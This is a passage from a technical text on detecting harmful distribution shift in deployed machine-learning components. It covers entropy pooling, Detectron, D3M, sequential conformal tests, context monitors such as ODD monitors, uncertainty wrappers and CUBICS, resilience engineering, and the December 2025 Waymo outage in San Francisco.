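Some invented numbers show how much pooling can gain. Suppose a network's entropy on normal images averages 0.30 nats with a standard deviation of 0.25. After the context changes, the average is 0.36 and the spread is the same. The gap is only 0.24 standard deviations. If entropy followed a bell curve in both cases, the AUROC for a single image would be

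$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.24}{\sqrt 2}\right) \approx 0.57,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images would catch only 8% of changed ones.

The average of $n$ independent images varies much less, with a standard deviation of $0.25/\sqrt n$. To detect the change 90% of the time with 5% false alarms, the gap of 0.06 has to cover $1.645 + 1.282$ of these smaller standard deviations, which gives

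$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\times 0.25}{0.06}\right)^2 \approx 149.$$

Averaging entropy over about 150 independent images turns a nearly useless signal into a fairly good one. The monitor would raise an alarm whenever that average exceeded 0.334.

At ten frames a second, 150 frames take 15 seconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 300 metres. The wait would be longer in practice because successive frames are not independent. If the entropies of neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily as frames get further apart, 19 frames provide about as much information as one independent frame. The monitor then needs about 2,850 frames, which take nearly five minutes. Skipping frames would save computation but wouldn't shorten the wait.

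The number of images required is inversely proportional to the square of the gap in average entropy. If dense fog doubled the average entropy to 0.60, six independent images would be enough. Pooling images therefore helps most with mild, lasting changes, where a delay of minutes may be tolerable, and least with a sudden loss of visibility.

### Has the distribution changed, or the performance?

Comparing averages misses a change that alters the spread of scores but not their average. A *two-sample test* can compare the whole distribution of scores in a new batch with that of a reference batch. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, for example, compares the share of scores below each possible value in the two batches and measures the largest difference.

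*Black box shift detection* (BBSD) applies this test to a classifier's softmax outputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, cite earlier work in which about 200 independent images were enough to detect several artificial changes, such as cropping and rotation. They also note that different input distributions can produce the same output distribution, so a test on outputs can miss a covariate shift.

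A two-sample test also detects differences that don't matter. In the entropy example, it would detect a rise from 0.30 to 0.31 with about 5,400 independent images. A busier shopping street could easily cause such a rise while the network labels everything as accurately as before. As the monitor collects more data, it flags smaller differences, so a significant result becomes less informative about harm.

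Ginsberg and colleagues try to make the test account for whether a shift is harmful. They start from the range of input distributions on which a classifier can be expected to work. This range is usually wider than the training data because engineers design networks to be insensitive to things like an object's position. A harmful covariate shift moves the inputs outside that range. Nobody can specify the range, but one can look for signs that new inputs fall outside it.

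### Detectron: searching for a classifier that disagrees

The sign of harmful change is that another classifier, just as good on the training data, gives different answers on the new inputs. Deep ensembles use the same idea, but disagreement among their members arises by chance. Detectron, a method from Ginsberg and colleagues, searches for a classifier that disagrees.

Suppose a deployed classifier $f$ has just processed 50 new inputs without labels. Detectron trains another classifier $g$ of the same type to give the right labels on the original training data and, where possible, to contradict $f$ on the new inputs. Apart from a constant factor, it minimises

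$$\sum_{\text{training}} \ell\big(g(x), y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{new}} \tilde\ell\big(g(x), f(x)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual training loss, and $\tilde\ell$ is small when $g$ spreads its probability over the classes that $f$ did not choose. The weight $\lambda$ is 1/(number of new inputs + 1), so with 50 new inputs $\lambda = 1/51$. If agreement on one training example counts for 1, contradicting $f$ on all 50 new inputs counts for only 50/51 in total. This is less than the loss from giving up agreement on even one training example, so $g$ should contradict $f$ only where the training data allow it.

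Detectron then removes the inputs on which $g$ disagreed with $f$ and trains another classifier to disagree with $f$ on the rest. It repeats this for up to five classifiers. The test statistic is the share of the 50 inputs on which at least one classifier disagreed with $f$.

Some disagreement is possible even on normal data, so for comparison, Detectron also runs the whole procedure on 100 random batches of 50 normal inputs not used for training. It raises an alarm if the share of disagreements in the new batch is higher than in 95% of these runs. Another version of Detectron compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged output instead of counting disagreements.

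In one experiment, Ginsberg and colleagues found that $f$ was more accurate on the inputs where every attempt to contradict it failed. The inputs on which the first few classifiers contradicted $f$ were therefore largely those it got wrong, so the statistic is related to actual errors.

The search has to stop in time, though, because after too many rounds of training the new classifiers learn to disagree with $f$ on every input, normal or changed, and the difference disappears. Detectron also needs the original training data and a lot of computation each time it tests a batch. Both would be hard to provide in a car, and privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping patient records for this purpose.

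All three shifts in the main comparison lowered the classifiers' performance. Detectron's high detection rates there show that it is sensitive to harmful shifts, but the comparison didn't test whether it also flags harmless ones.

### D3M: the same idea without retraining

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) addresses both the computation needed to train new classifiers and the problem of harmless shifts. Its three-step method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), samples alternative predictions instead of training new classifiers.

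Engineers first train the network with a Bayesian last layer, which outputs a mean and a variance for each logit. The deployed model outputs the average prediction over this distribution.

D3M then builds a reference from normal data. For a batch of, say, 50 held-out inputs, it draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers. For each set, it samples logits for every input, turns them into probabilities with softmax and draws a label at random from those probabilities. It calculates how often each set disagrees with the deployed model and keeps the largest of the 5,000 disagreement rates. It repeats this for 1,000 batches, and the resulting 1,000 maxima form the reference.

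In operation, D3M calculates the same maximum for each new batch. At a significance level of 0.10, it raises an alarm if that maximum falls in the top 10% of the reference maxima. For example, if 90% of the reference maxima lie below 0.24, a new batch of 50 inputs triggers an alarm when any of its 5,000 alternatives disagrees with the deployed model on 12 or more inputs.

Because D3M draws labels at random, it is closer to simple uncertainty scores than its description suggests. The chance that a drawn label differs from the deployed model's answer is exactly 1 minus the MSP of the model's averaged prediction, unless engineers rescale the logits first, which Nguyen and colleagues did for only one of their four datasets. The largest disagreement in a batch therefore depends mainly on the batch's average MSP. D3M largely pools the component's own uncertainty and compares it with a carefully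 built reference, so it would also miss the dogs that Li and colleagues' network confidently labelled as trucks, however many D3M collected.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three standard datasets. CIFAR-10.1 contains small photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the training set, as closely as possible, and many classifiers do slightly worse on it. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, with training images from three hospitals and changed ones from another. The heart disease data come from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, with patients in Switzerland and Long Beach as the change. The table gives the share of changed batches that each method detected, and for D3M also the standard deviation over ten runs:

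| Changed data | Inputs per batch | D3M | Detectron | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.89 ± 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Heart disease | 10 | 0.38 ± 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Heart disease | 20 | 0.25 ± 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Heart disease | 50 | 0.69 ± 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

On Camelyon17, ten images were enough for both disagreement methods to detect the change, while the entropy of an ordinary ensemble revealed almost nothing. With 50 images the ensemble reached 0.82, so part of the disagreement methods' advantage is that they need fewer images.

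The comparison probably makes D3M look better than it is. Nguyen and colleagues say they used a significance level of 0.10 in all their experiments, but their figures for Detectron and deep ensembles are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues had published for a level of 0.05. If they are the same results, D3M was allowed twice as many false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues also left out the entropy version of Detectron, which had detected the change in 92% of CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50. They chose D3M's settings partly for a high detection rate on the changed data, and counted only runs with a false-alarm rate below 0.10 on fresh normal data. An engineer can check for false alarms before deployment, but cannot tune the settings on a change that has not happened yet.

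D3M's results on small batches also vary a lot between runs. With 20 heart patients, the standard deviation of 0.28 exceeds the average detection rate of 0.25. A hospital would install a monitor from a single run. That monitor might miss almost every change, and the hospital could not tell this from normal data. Larger batches largely solve this problem. With 200 inputs, D3M detected 0.99 of the changed batches for both heart disease and CIFAR-10.1, and all of them for Camelyon17.

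### Harmless and harmful shift in one hospital network

In the test most relevant to the argument about harm, Nguyen and colleagues used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a network to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, and tested batches of 200 patients at a significance level of 0.05.

The network was first trained on patients admitted before 2018 and run on data from each later half-year up to the end of 2021. Its performance hardly fell, so a monitor should not have raised an alarm. D3M raised few alarms over the whole period, while several of the comparison methods raised more.

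The harmful-shift experiment used a network trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually added patients over 85 to the test batches. Within 14 days, 0.82% of the younger group had died, compared with 7.82% of the older group. The network's performance dropped clearly as the share of older patients grew, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

All the methods detected the age shift. D3M's advantage was that it also ignored four years of harmless drift. This supports the case for monitoring harm, but the evidence comes from one prediction task with one harmless shift and one extreme harmful shift.

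Disagreement shows that harm is possible, which is not the same as showing that it has occurred. Nguyen and colleagues' theory makes the difference clear. It treats a shift as deteriorating if some classifier that does well on the training distribution disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old. The largest possible increase in disagreement is

$$\xi = \mathrm{TV} - 2\eta.$$

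TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of old and new inputs, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The term $\eta$ measures how far the available classifiers fall short of one that agrees with the deployed model on old inputs and contradicts it on new ones. Suppose TV is 0.3. With a rigid type of classifier and $\eta = 0.15$, $\xi$ is zero and the shift counts as harmless. With a very flexible type, such as modern neural networks, and $\eta = 0.01$, $\xi$ is 0.28 and the same shift counts as deteriorating, even if the deployed model answers every new input correctly.

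According to the theory, D3M can also fail no matter how much data it collects. If the classifiers can already disagree as much on normal data as on changed data, the detection rate is about as low as the false-alarm rate. To avoid this, Nguyen and colleagues propose training a more accurate model in the first place.

Harmless shifts remain a difficulty in newer work. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) introduces CALD, a monitor for networks pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. CALD briefly retrains the part of the network that produces the answer and uses the effect of that retraining as its signal. Across 14 datasets, it balanced catching harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones better than any other method compared, including 15 existing methods. It still reacted strongly to harmless shifts on five datasets, and the paper argues that no monitor based on a network's features can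 match its alarms perfectly to harm.

### Tests that can run continuously

A batch test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to each run of the test. A car that tested a new batch every 15 seconds would run 240 tests an hour and raise about 12 false alarms, the first probably within three and a half minutes.

Choosing a larger batch doesn't solve this, because nobody knows in advance how much data a test will need to detect a given change. After an inconclusive test, one can collect more data and test again, but *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) points out that repeated testing needs a correction that makes the test less likely to detect a real change.

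A *conformal test martingale* avoids this by treating the test as a series of bets. Vladimir Vovk and others developed the method, and Prinster and colleagues explain it. Each new input gets a score for how strange it is, such as its entropy. The *conformal p-value* is roughly the share of reference scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

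A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the next p-value $p$ will be low. One simple bet multiplies the wealth by $1.5 - p$. A p-value of 0.1 raises the wealth by 40%, and one of 0.9 lowers it by 40%. As long as nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. After a change that makes inputs look stranger, low p-values become more common and the wealth tends to grow. Ville's inequality then limits false alarms:

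$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

If the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the monitor runs for years and checks after every input.

In the earlier entropy example, the average p-value would fall from 0.50 to about 0.43. If the bettor started at the moment of the change, the wealth would reach 20 after about 120 independent inputs on average, so the lasting guarantee need not slow detection much. But the bettor doesn't know when the change will come, and losses before then can delay the alarm. Prinster and colleagues therefore split the wealth, betting some on low p-values and some on high ones, and holding some back.

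The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the inputs is equally likely as long as nothing has changed. Raw video violates this assumption, so a run of difficult frames at one junction could make the bettor rich even if the context hasn't changed. Engineers would have to use frames far enough apart to be nearly independent, so the monitor would again need minutes to react to a mild change.

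The choice of reference data causes another problem. In the standard method, each new score joins the reference after it is tested. If fog persists, the reference fills with foggy images, and new ones no longer look unusual. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination and avoids it by comparing every new score with a fixed reference. All the p-values then depend on the same sample, so the usual proof, which assumes they are independent, no longer applies. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) accounts for this dependence in its bets and restores the guarantee. Applied work does not always have such a proof. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reuses one fixed reference and reports its low false-alarm rate as a measured result for the durations tested.

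An ordinary martingale detects any change in the scores, harmless or not. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, adapts to mild shifts first. When the mix of inputs changes, it gives more weight to the reference cases that resemble the new inputs, and bets only against changes that remain after this adjustment. In simulated versions of the sepsis example, averaged over 20 runs, WATCH raised no alarm when patients became younger, but raised one when they became much older or when the risk at a given age changed. A second martingale that used only the inputs did not react to the change in risk, which let WATCH identify the cause of that alarm. WATCH needs labels because it detects such a change by scoring each prediction against the correct answer.

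Amoukou and colleagues designed a sequential test for harmful shift that needs no labels in operation. It builds on a method by Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas, which tracks a model's actual errors and raises an alarm when a lower bound on their average exceeds the normal level by more than a set tolerance. The new test replaces the actual errors with the output of a second model trained to predict them.

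The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to rank difficult inputs above easy ones. The researchers use labelled data to choose a threshold above which most inputs have large errors. In operation, the test counts how many inputs exceed it. Amoukou and colleagues note that any score correlated with error could replace the second model. For a well-calibrated classifier with two classes, they suggest using the classifier's own predicted probability. A component's uncertainty could therefore serve as the input to a sequential test.

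To try the test on natural shifts, the researchers trained models on US census data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then ran them on data from other states and later years. The test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. On average, it needed data on about 430 people after a shift began before it raised the alarm. A simpler version that tracked the average predicted error detected 1% of the harmful shifts. Some of the shifts the test missed may have been trivial, because the researchers counted any rise in error as harmful.

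The false-alarm guarantee of this test requires an extra assumption. Some inputs exceed the threshold although the model handles them well, and the share of such inputs must not rise in operation. A shift towards unfamiliar but easy inputs could break this assumption, even though the test is supposed to ignore harmless shifts of this kind. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic data.

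### When only the right answer changes

Suppose doctors lower the threshold for hypertension, and a fifth of patients have readings between the old value and the new one. A diagnostic network that was always right under the old rule is now wrong about one patient in five. The patients and their readings are the same, and so are the network's answers, its entropy and its disagreement with other networks trained on the old labels. A monitor that uses only these therefore can't detect the change.

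A short proof covers every monitor that works without labels. Let $T$ be any statistic of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as an average entropy, a disagreement rate or a bettor's wealth. If $Q(x) = P(x)$, the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so $T$ has the same distribution too:

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{changed}) = P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{unchanged}).$$

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag this change 5% of the time. No larger batch, better network or longer wait raises that rate. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument and confirms it in simulation. When only the relation between inputs and answers changed, none of its label-free measures moved in any time window.

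Real changes often affect both the inputs and the right answer for a given input. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a label-free test can detect a concept shift that also changes the inputs. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that, with suitable assumptions, unlabelled data can reveal more than covariate shift. For example, if a disease always looks the same on a scan but becomes more common, the mix of scans changes too. In both cases the monitor still depends on a change in the inputs. The proofs behind Detectron and D3M therefore assume that the right answer for a given input stays the same.

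Estimates based on confidence may even overstate accuracy in such a case. A common industrial method estimates a classifier's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities, assuming they are calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that a concept shift destroys this calibration, and that the estimate is then typically too high.

Labels remove the limit, because they let a monitor count actual errors, but they often arrive late. A bank learns months after granting a loan whether the customer has defaulted, and a hospital may have to wait for laboratory results. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated the effect of such delays on a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. No label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. A monitor with immediate labels raised an alarm soon after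 the decline began, and delaying the labels by one week postponed the alarm by about a week. When labels were delayed by months or years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm never came within the simulated period.

By the same kind of calculation as in the entropy example, about 250 labelled positive predictions are enough to detect a fall from 0.78 to 0.70 with 90% probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, so the amount of labelled data was not the obstacle. A carmaker could in principle get labels faster than a bank by sending a small random sample of images to human annotators every day, if the annotators know the new rules.

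Late labels can also be misleading if their arrival depends on the model's decisions. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) shows that an error estimate is biased if the choice of which cases get labelled depends on the model or the answer. If neither that choice nor the delay depends on them, the estimate is only late. Checking some cases at random, including rejected ones, would reduce the bias. Until the labels arrive, a label-free test can give an early warning, as *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) proposes, and the labels can later confirm or correct it.

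## The case for sensing context outside the component

When a car enters a city that forbids turning right on red, its camera images may look the same as before, but a satellite receiver and a map can reveal the change. This is one reason some engineers want a system to observe its context without relying on the component whose fitness is in doubt.

The other reason is that a component's assessment of its own condition may be unreliable. A network that detects the road incorrectly in fog calculates its uncertainty from the same features that caused the error. Tired drivers can also misjudge their own alertness, so many lorries carry a tachograph, which records driving hours and does not depend on how alert drivers feel.

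The turning example can be made precise. Let $c$ be a condition that the component does not observe, such as the city. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c \mid x).$$

The component learns the left-hand side, which averages over the conditions in its training data. If every training city allowed the turn, the component learns to turn. If the image looks the same in every city, the system needs other information, such as a direct measurement of $c$, to detect that a city bans the turn.

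Information from outside the component also helps to explain an alarm. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, reviewed 94 studies of monitoring that uses such information. They describe an online shop with a model that predicts which customers will leave. Visits by younger users suddenly drop, and a statistical test raises an alarm. The shop may be running a campaign for older customers, in which case nothing needs to change. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger people behave, so that the model needs retraining. Or a software fault may have corrupted the data. The drop looks the same in all three cases, so the shop needs its marketing calendar, market news and error logs to tell them apart. An adaptation manager has the same difficulty choosing between slowing down, changing sensors and looking up new traffic rules.

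Delseny and colleagues describe the resulting design as a learned component surrounded by simple monitors and controllers. When a monitor detects a problem, the system switches to a controller that performs less well but is easier to trust. They note that conventional software can sometimes do the monitoring. However, engineers usually choose machine learning because no conventional program does the task as well, so a conventional monitor has to check something much easier, such as how heavily it is raining when the task is to find pedestrians.

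### ODD monitors

The simplest such check is an *ODD monitor*, which compares measured conditions with the limits of the operational design domain. A manufacturer might approve a driving function for light above 1,000 lux, rain below 4 millimetres an hour and roads inside a mapped area. The monitor needs a light sensor, a rain sensor and a satellite receiver, and raises an alarm when any reading crosses its limit.

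Engineers can test these sensors under controlled conditions. The monitor can react without first collecting hundreds of images, and it can warn the system before the learned component makes a mistake. It also identifies the condition that changed, which a single uncertainty value cannot show.

But the monitor checks whether the car is inside its ODD, not whether the component works. When low sun blinds the camera, the light sensor may read 50,000 lux, well within the permitted range. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, point out that runtime monitors typically report only whether the system has violated a constraint and don't estimate how likely the component is to fail. Setting the rain limit sensibly requires knowing how the error rate depends on rain.

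### Uncertainty wrappers

Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed a way to estimate that dependence. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (Kläs, 2018) divides the uncertainty of a learned model's answers into three parts. The first remains even under good conditions, because no model fits perfectly. The second comes from poor input, such as an image taken in bad light. The third arises when someone uses the model outside the scope for which engineers trained and validated it.

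Kläs and Sembach built on this division in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). An *uncertainty wrapper* is software around a model that uses the circumstances to estimate the chance that the model's answer is wrong, so the model does not have to estimate this itself. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes the wrapper's parts. A scope model collects information about whether the input belongs to the intended application, and the wrapper uses this to estimate the probability that it does not. A decision tree accounts for input quality by grouping inputs according to measurable factors and assigning each group an error rate. Engineers calibrate these rates with data that represent the intended application and that they did not use to build the tree.

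Suppose that a wrapper around a pedestrian detector has a group for heavy rain with low sun, and that the detector was wrong on 18 of the 200 calibration images in it. The observed error rate is 9%. A cautious engineer might use 13%, roughly the upper limit of what the true rate could be at 95% confidence. With the simpler figure, and a 5% chance that the current image is out of scope, the estimate becomes

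$$1 - (1 - 0.05)(1 - 0.09) = 0.1355,$$

or about 14%, if every out-of-scope answer counts as wrong.

This calculation doesn't use the detector's own confidence. If the detector gives a wrong answer with high confidence in heavy rain, the wrapper still reports 14%. But the wrapper also gives the same estimate for two images in the same group, even if a pedestrian is plainly visible in one and half hidden in the other. At a group's boundary, a tiny increase in rain can change the estimate abruptly. The 2022 study aimed to reduce these jumps.

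The error rates hold only while the calibration data still represent the inputs in each group. After a context change they may not, so the scope model has to detect when the old rates no longer apply. The scope model is also the easiest part for engineers to leave out. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes wrappers for models that analyse blood samples. It compares several sets of quality factors, including some that describe the whole sample instead of a single data point, but it does not implement a scope model because all the samples came from the intended application. It suggests that a scope model could use the normal range of the measurements, the patient's age and gender, or an out-of-distribution detector. The last option would bring back the difficulties of judging novelty from data alone.

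### CUBICS: performance by situation

CUBICS comes from Trapp's group and turns the same idea into contracts for an adaptive system. Herd and colleagues choose a few context dimensions and divide the ODD into one situation for each combination of their values. Rain (yes or no), wind (high or low) and time (day or night) give eight situations. The contract contains a separate guarantee for each one, such as how often the detector finds a person who is there.

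They represent each guarantee in *subjective logic*, a form of probability that keeps track of how much evidence supports an estimate. If the component has succeeded $r$ times and failed $s$ times in a situation, the belief $b$ that it works there, the remaining uncertainty $u$ and the expected success rate $E$ are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}, \qquad E = b + a\,u.$$

The base rate $a$, here 0.5, is what engineers assume before they have any evidence. With no observations, $u$ is 1 and $E$ equals the base rate. As observations accumulate, $u$ approaches 0. $u$ measures how little engineers know about the component's record, so it differs from the predictive uncertainty of the component's output.

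The system may be unable to determine which situation it is in. If it assigns a probability of 80% to rain and 20% to dry weather when the detector misses someone, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. It then combines the guarantees for each situation into one overall figure for the component, weighting each by how often that situation occurs.

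Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 cycles of operation in eight situations with known failure rates. CUBICS recovered the rates, though its estimates remained less certain for rare situations. CUBICS was always given the true situation, so the simulation didn't test how it splits evidence between situations.

They then applied CUBICS to YOLOv12, a network that detects objects in images. They trained it on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images with labels for the weather and time of day, and tested it on the 10,000 validation images. The results for people were:

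| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combined | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

Pooling all the observations gives an overall success rate of 0.653. Weighting the situations by frequency gives the same rate, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. The pooled figure looks precise, but it is a badly misleading estimate for a car in fog at dawn. A manager with information that the car was in that situation could rule out the camera configuration, whatever confidence the detector reported.

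The fog result is based on only 22 people. If those were independent trials, the true success rate would probably lie between 8% and 45%, still far below the rate on a clear day. But several of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, which would weaken the evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster, and that missing a distant, half-hidden person matters less than missing one in front of the car. They had only one observation of a truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. From that observation, CUBICS gives an expected success rate of 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667, which is more sensible than concluding that the detector never finds trucks in those conditions.

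A car would also have to recognise the situation. In the case study the weather came from the labels in BDD100K, so the results do not show how well a car could do this. Herd and colleagues simulated mistakes by moving some of the clear-day observations into other situations, which made the guarantees for those situations too optimistic, especially where data were scarce. They also report that the uncertainty rises with such mistakes, which they take as protection against false precision, but their formula implies the opposite. If a weather sensor mistook 1% of the clear-day observations for fog at dawn, the expected success rate for fog at dawn would rise from 0.25 to 0.51, while the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030.

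Adding context dimensions would make the estimates more specific but would quickly reduce the data available for each situation. Twelve yes-or-no conditions produce 4,096 situations, and the 24,650 people in the case study would provide an average of six observations for each. Herd and colleagues expect that a realistic ODD, with dozens of dimensions, would need a more efficient way to organise the situations. CUBICS also gives old evidence as much weight as new evidence, so a long record of good performance could hide a recent decline.

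### A solid body in the road

A monitor might not need to identify everything it detects. Writing for Fraunhofer IKS, Trapp responds to the familiar worry that a driverless car will hit a camel because nobody trained its object detector on camels. He says the context models in his adaptation layer need to represent only that a solid body is ahead and that a car cannot drive through it, whether it is a camel, a horse or a tree.

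This covers far more cases than a list of animals. It also suggests a way to catch a pedestrian whom the detector misses entirely and who therefore gets no confidence score. If radar or lidar measures a solid object where the camera's detector reports an empty road, the disagreement is a sign that something is wrong with the detector. A manager could respond without identifying the cause, whether fog, dirt or an unfamiliar animal.

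The concept of a solid body still has to be connected to a measurement. Lidar measures distances to surfaces, but a cloud of exhaust or a floating plastic bag can also return an echo. A car that braked hard for every echo would endanger the traffic behind it. To ignore the bag, the system needs a way to distinguish solid bodies from other things, and engineers would probably train a network for that. The concept also supports only some conclusions. The car can use it to infer that it should not drive through the camel, but not whether the camel is about to walk into the next lane. A flooded underpass is dangerous even with no solid body in it. Trapp accepts that a system cannot adapt to things it cannot sense or to relationships it lacks the concepts to represent.

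### Who chooses the conditions, and what measures them

ODD monitors, wrappers and CUBICS all require someone to choose in advance which conditions to measure. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their overall guarantee doesn't account for situations nobody has encountered or thought of, and they say every scenario-based approach has this weakness. If engineers record rain and darkness but not low sun, images with glare go into the record for clear days. A few such images will barely change that record's average, so the contract will still specify a 65% success rate when glare blinds the camera. Uncertainty was originally attractive because it might reveal a change that no one had listed.

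According to Leest and colleagues, engineers often use their own judgement rather than a systematic method to choose which conditions trigger an alert, such as a change of more than ten per cent in the share of premium accounts. Many record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes, so the next team cannot reuse or question them. Thresholds set without domain knowledge also tend to cause too many alarms.

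Many important conditions have no simple sensor:

| Condition | Possible measurement | Does it need learned perception? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Satellite receiver and map | No |
| Darkness | Light sensor | No |
| Rain | Sensor on the windscreen | No |
| Roadworks | Camera, or a message from the road authority | With a camera, usually |
| Dense crowd | Camera or lidar | Usually |
| Traffic light without power | Camera, or data from the electricity company | With a camera, usually |

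A second network may make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a detector fails in 1% of situations. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to how hard the image is, and it misses 10% of the detector's failures, both fail together in 0.1% of situations. If both networks use the same camera and the monitor misses 80% of those failures, the figure is 0.8%, and the monitor catches only a fifth of the detector's failures. Delseny and colleagues list ways to make learned components differ, including separate training data, other types of model and different sensors, but add that engineers find it hard to demonstrate that such components are independent. A different sensor seems the most useful remedy for glare, because two networks trained on different images would still receive the same degraded image from a shared camera.

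Sensing context outside the component therefore works best when the condition is known in advance and a simple instrument can measure it. The system needs another way to detect changes that nobody anticipated.

### People and organisations as part of the system

Safety scientists who study hospitals, aircraft and power plants usually find that people provide this help. Erik Hollnagel describes resilient performance as four abilities of an organisation: responding to what happens, monitoring what could soon become a problem, anticipating developments further ahead, and learning from experience. For a fleet of driverless cars in a foggy region, responding means slowing down, and monitoring means detecting the fog as it forms. Anticipating could mean reading the forecast and keeping some cars in the depot, and learning could mean changing the rules after a bad morning. A component's uncertainty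 helps only with monitoring.

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), David Woods observes that all systems have limits. He calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past those limits. *Graceful extensibility* is the opposite, the ability to stretch beyond them by bringing in new resources and setting new priorities. An emergency ward does this after a mass casualty event, when staff change how they work to cope with more patients than the ward normally handles.

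A system is saturated when responding to current demands has used up its capacity to respond to more. Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation by comparing the remaining capacity with what current and coming events will require. In his account, systems fail when they run out of capacity as disturbances spread, when groups with different local goals work against each other, or when people keep to a plan that no longer fits.

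Woods thinks designers cannot solve this by drawing the limits more carefully, because the limits move and people tend to be overconfident about where they lie. Staff notice a bottleneck early and fill the gap, which can hide how brittle the design is. Managers who see only the good results may then cut the spare staff who produced them. *Dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021) explains that people matter here because, when a failure is completely new, operators have to work out on the spot what to do and then change the system so that it functions again. The adaptation manager in Trapp's design cannot do this because its configurations are prepared in advance.

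Woods (2018) argues that the ability to recognise a change and stretch to meet it must exist before anyone needs to adapt. His evidence is mostly case studies, which show how people extend a system's limits but do not measure how often they succeed. A recent failure of driverless taxis shows what can happen when that ability falls short.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo operates driverless taxis there and designed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote employee and waits for the answer before proceeding.

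The cars generally recognised the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reported that they had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The resulting backlog delayed the answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed timeline. It detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and for several hours its cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests began to rise far above normal, and responses took longer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 p.m.

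Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of Waymo's cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition of a stop lasting two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the others. Waymo says that some of the stops were due to ordinary congestion rather than a dark signal, and that it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car needed help.

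City records show the effect on emergency services. The *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency warns that it didn't design its records to measure the effect of driverless cars, and that staff probably underreported incidents because they had more urgent work.

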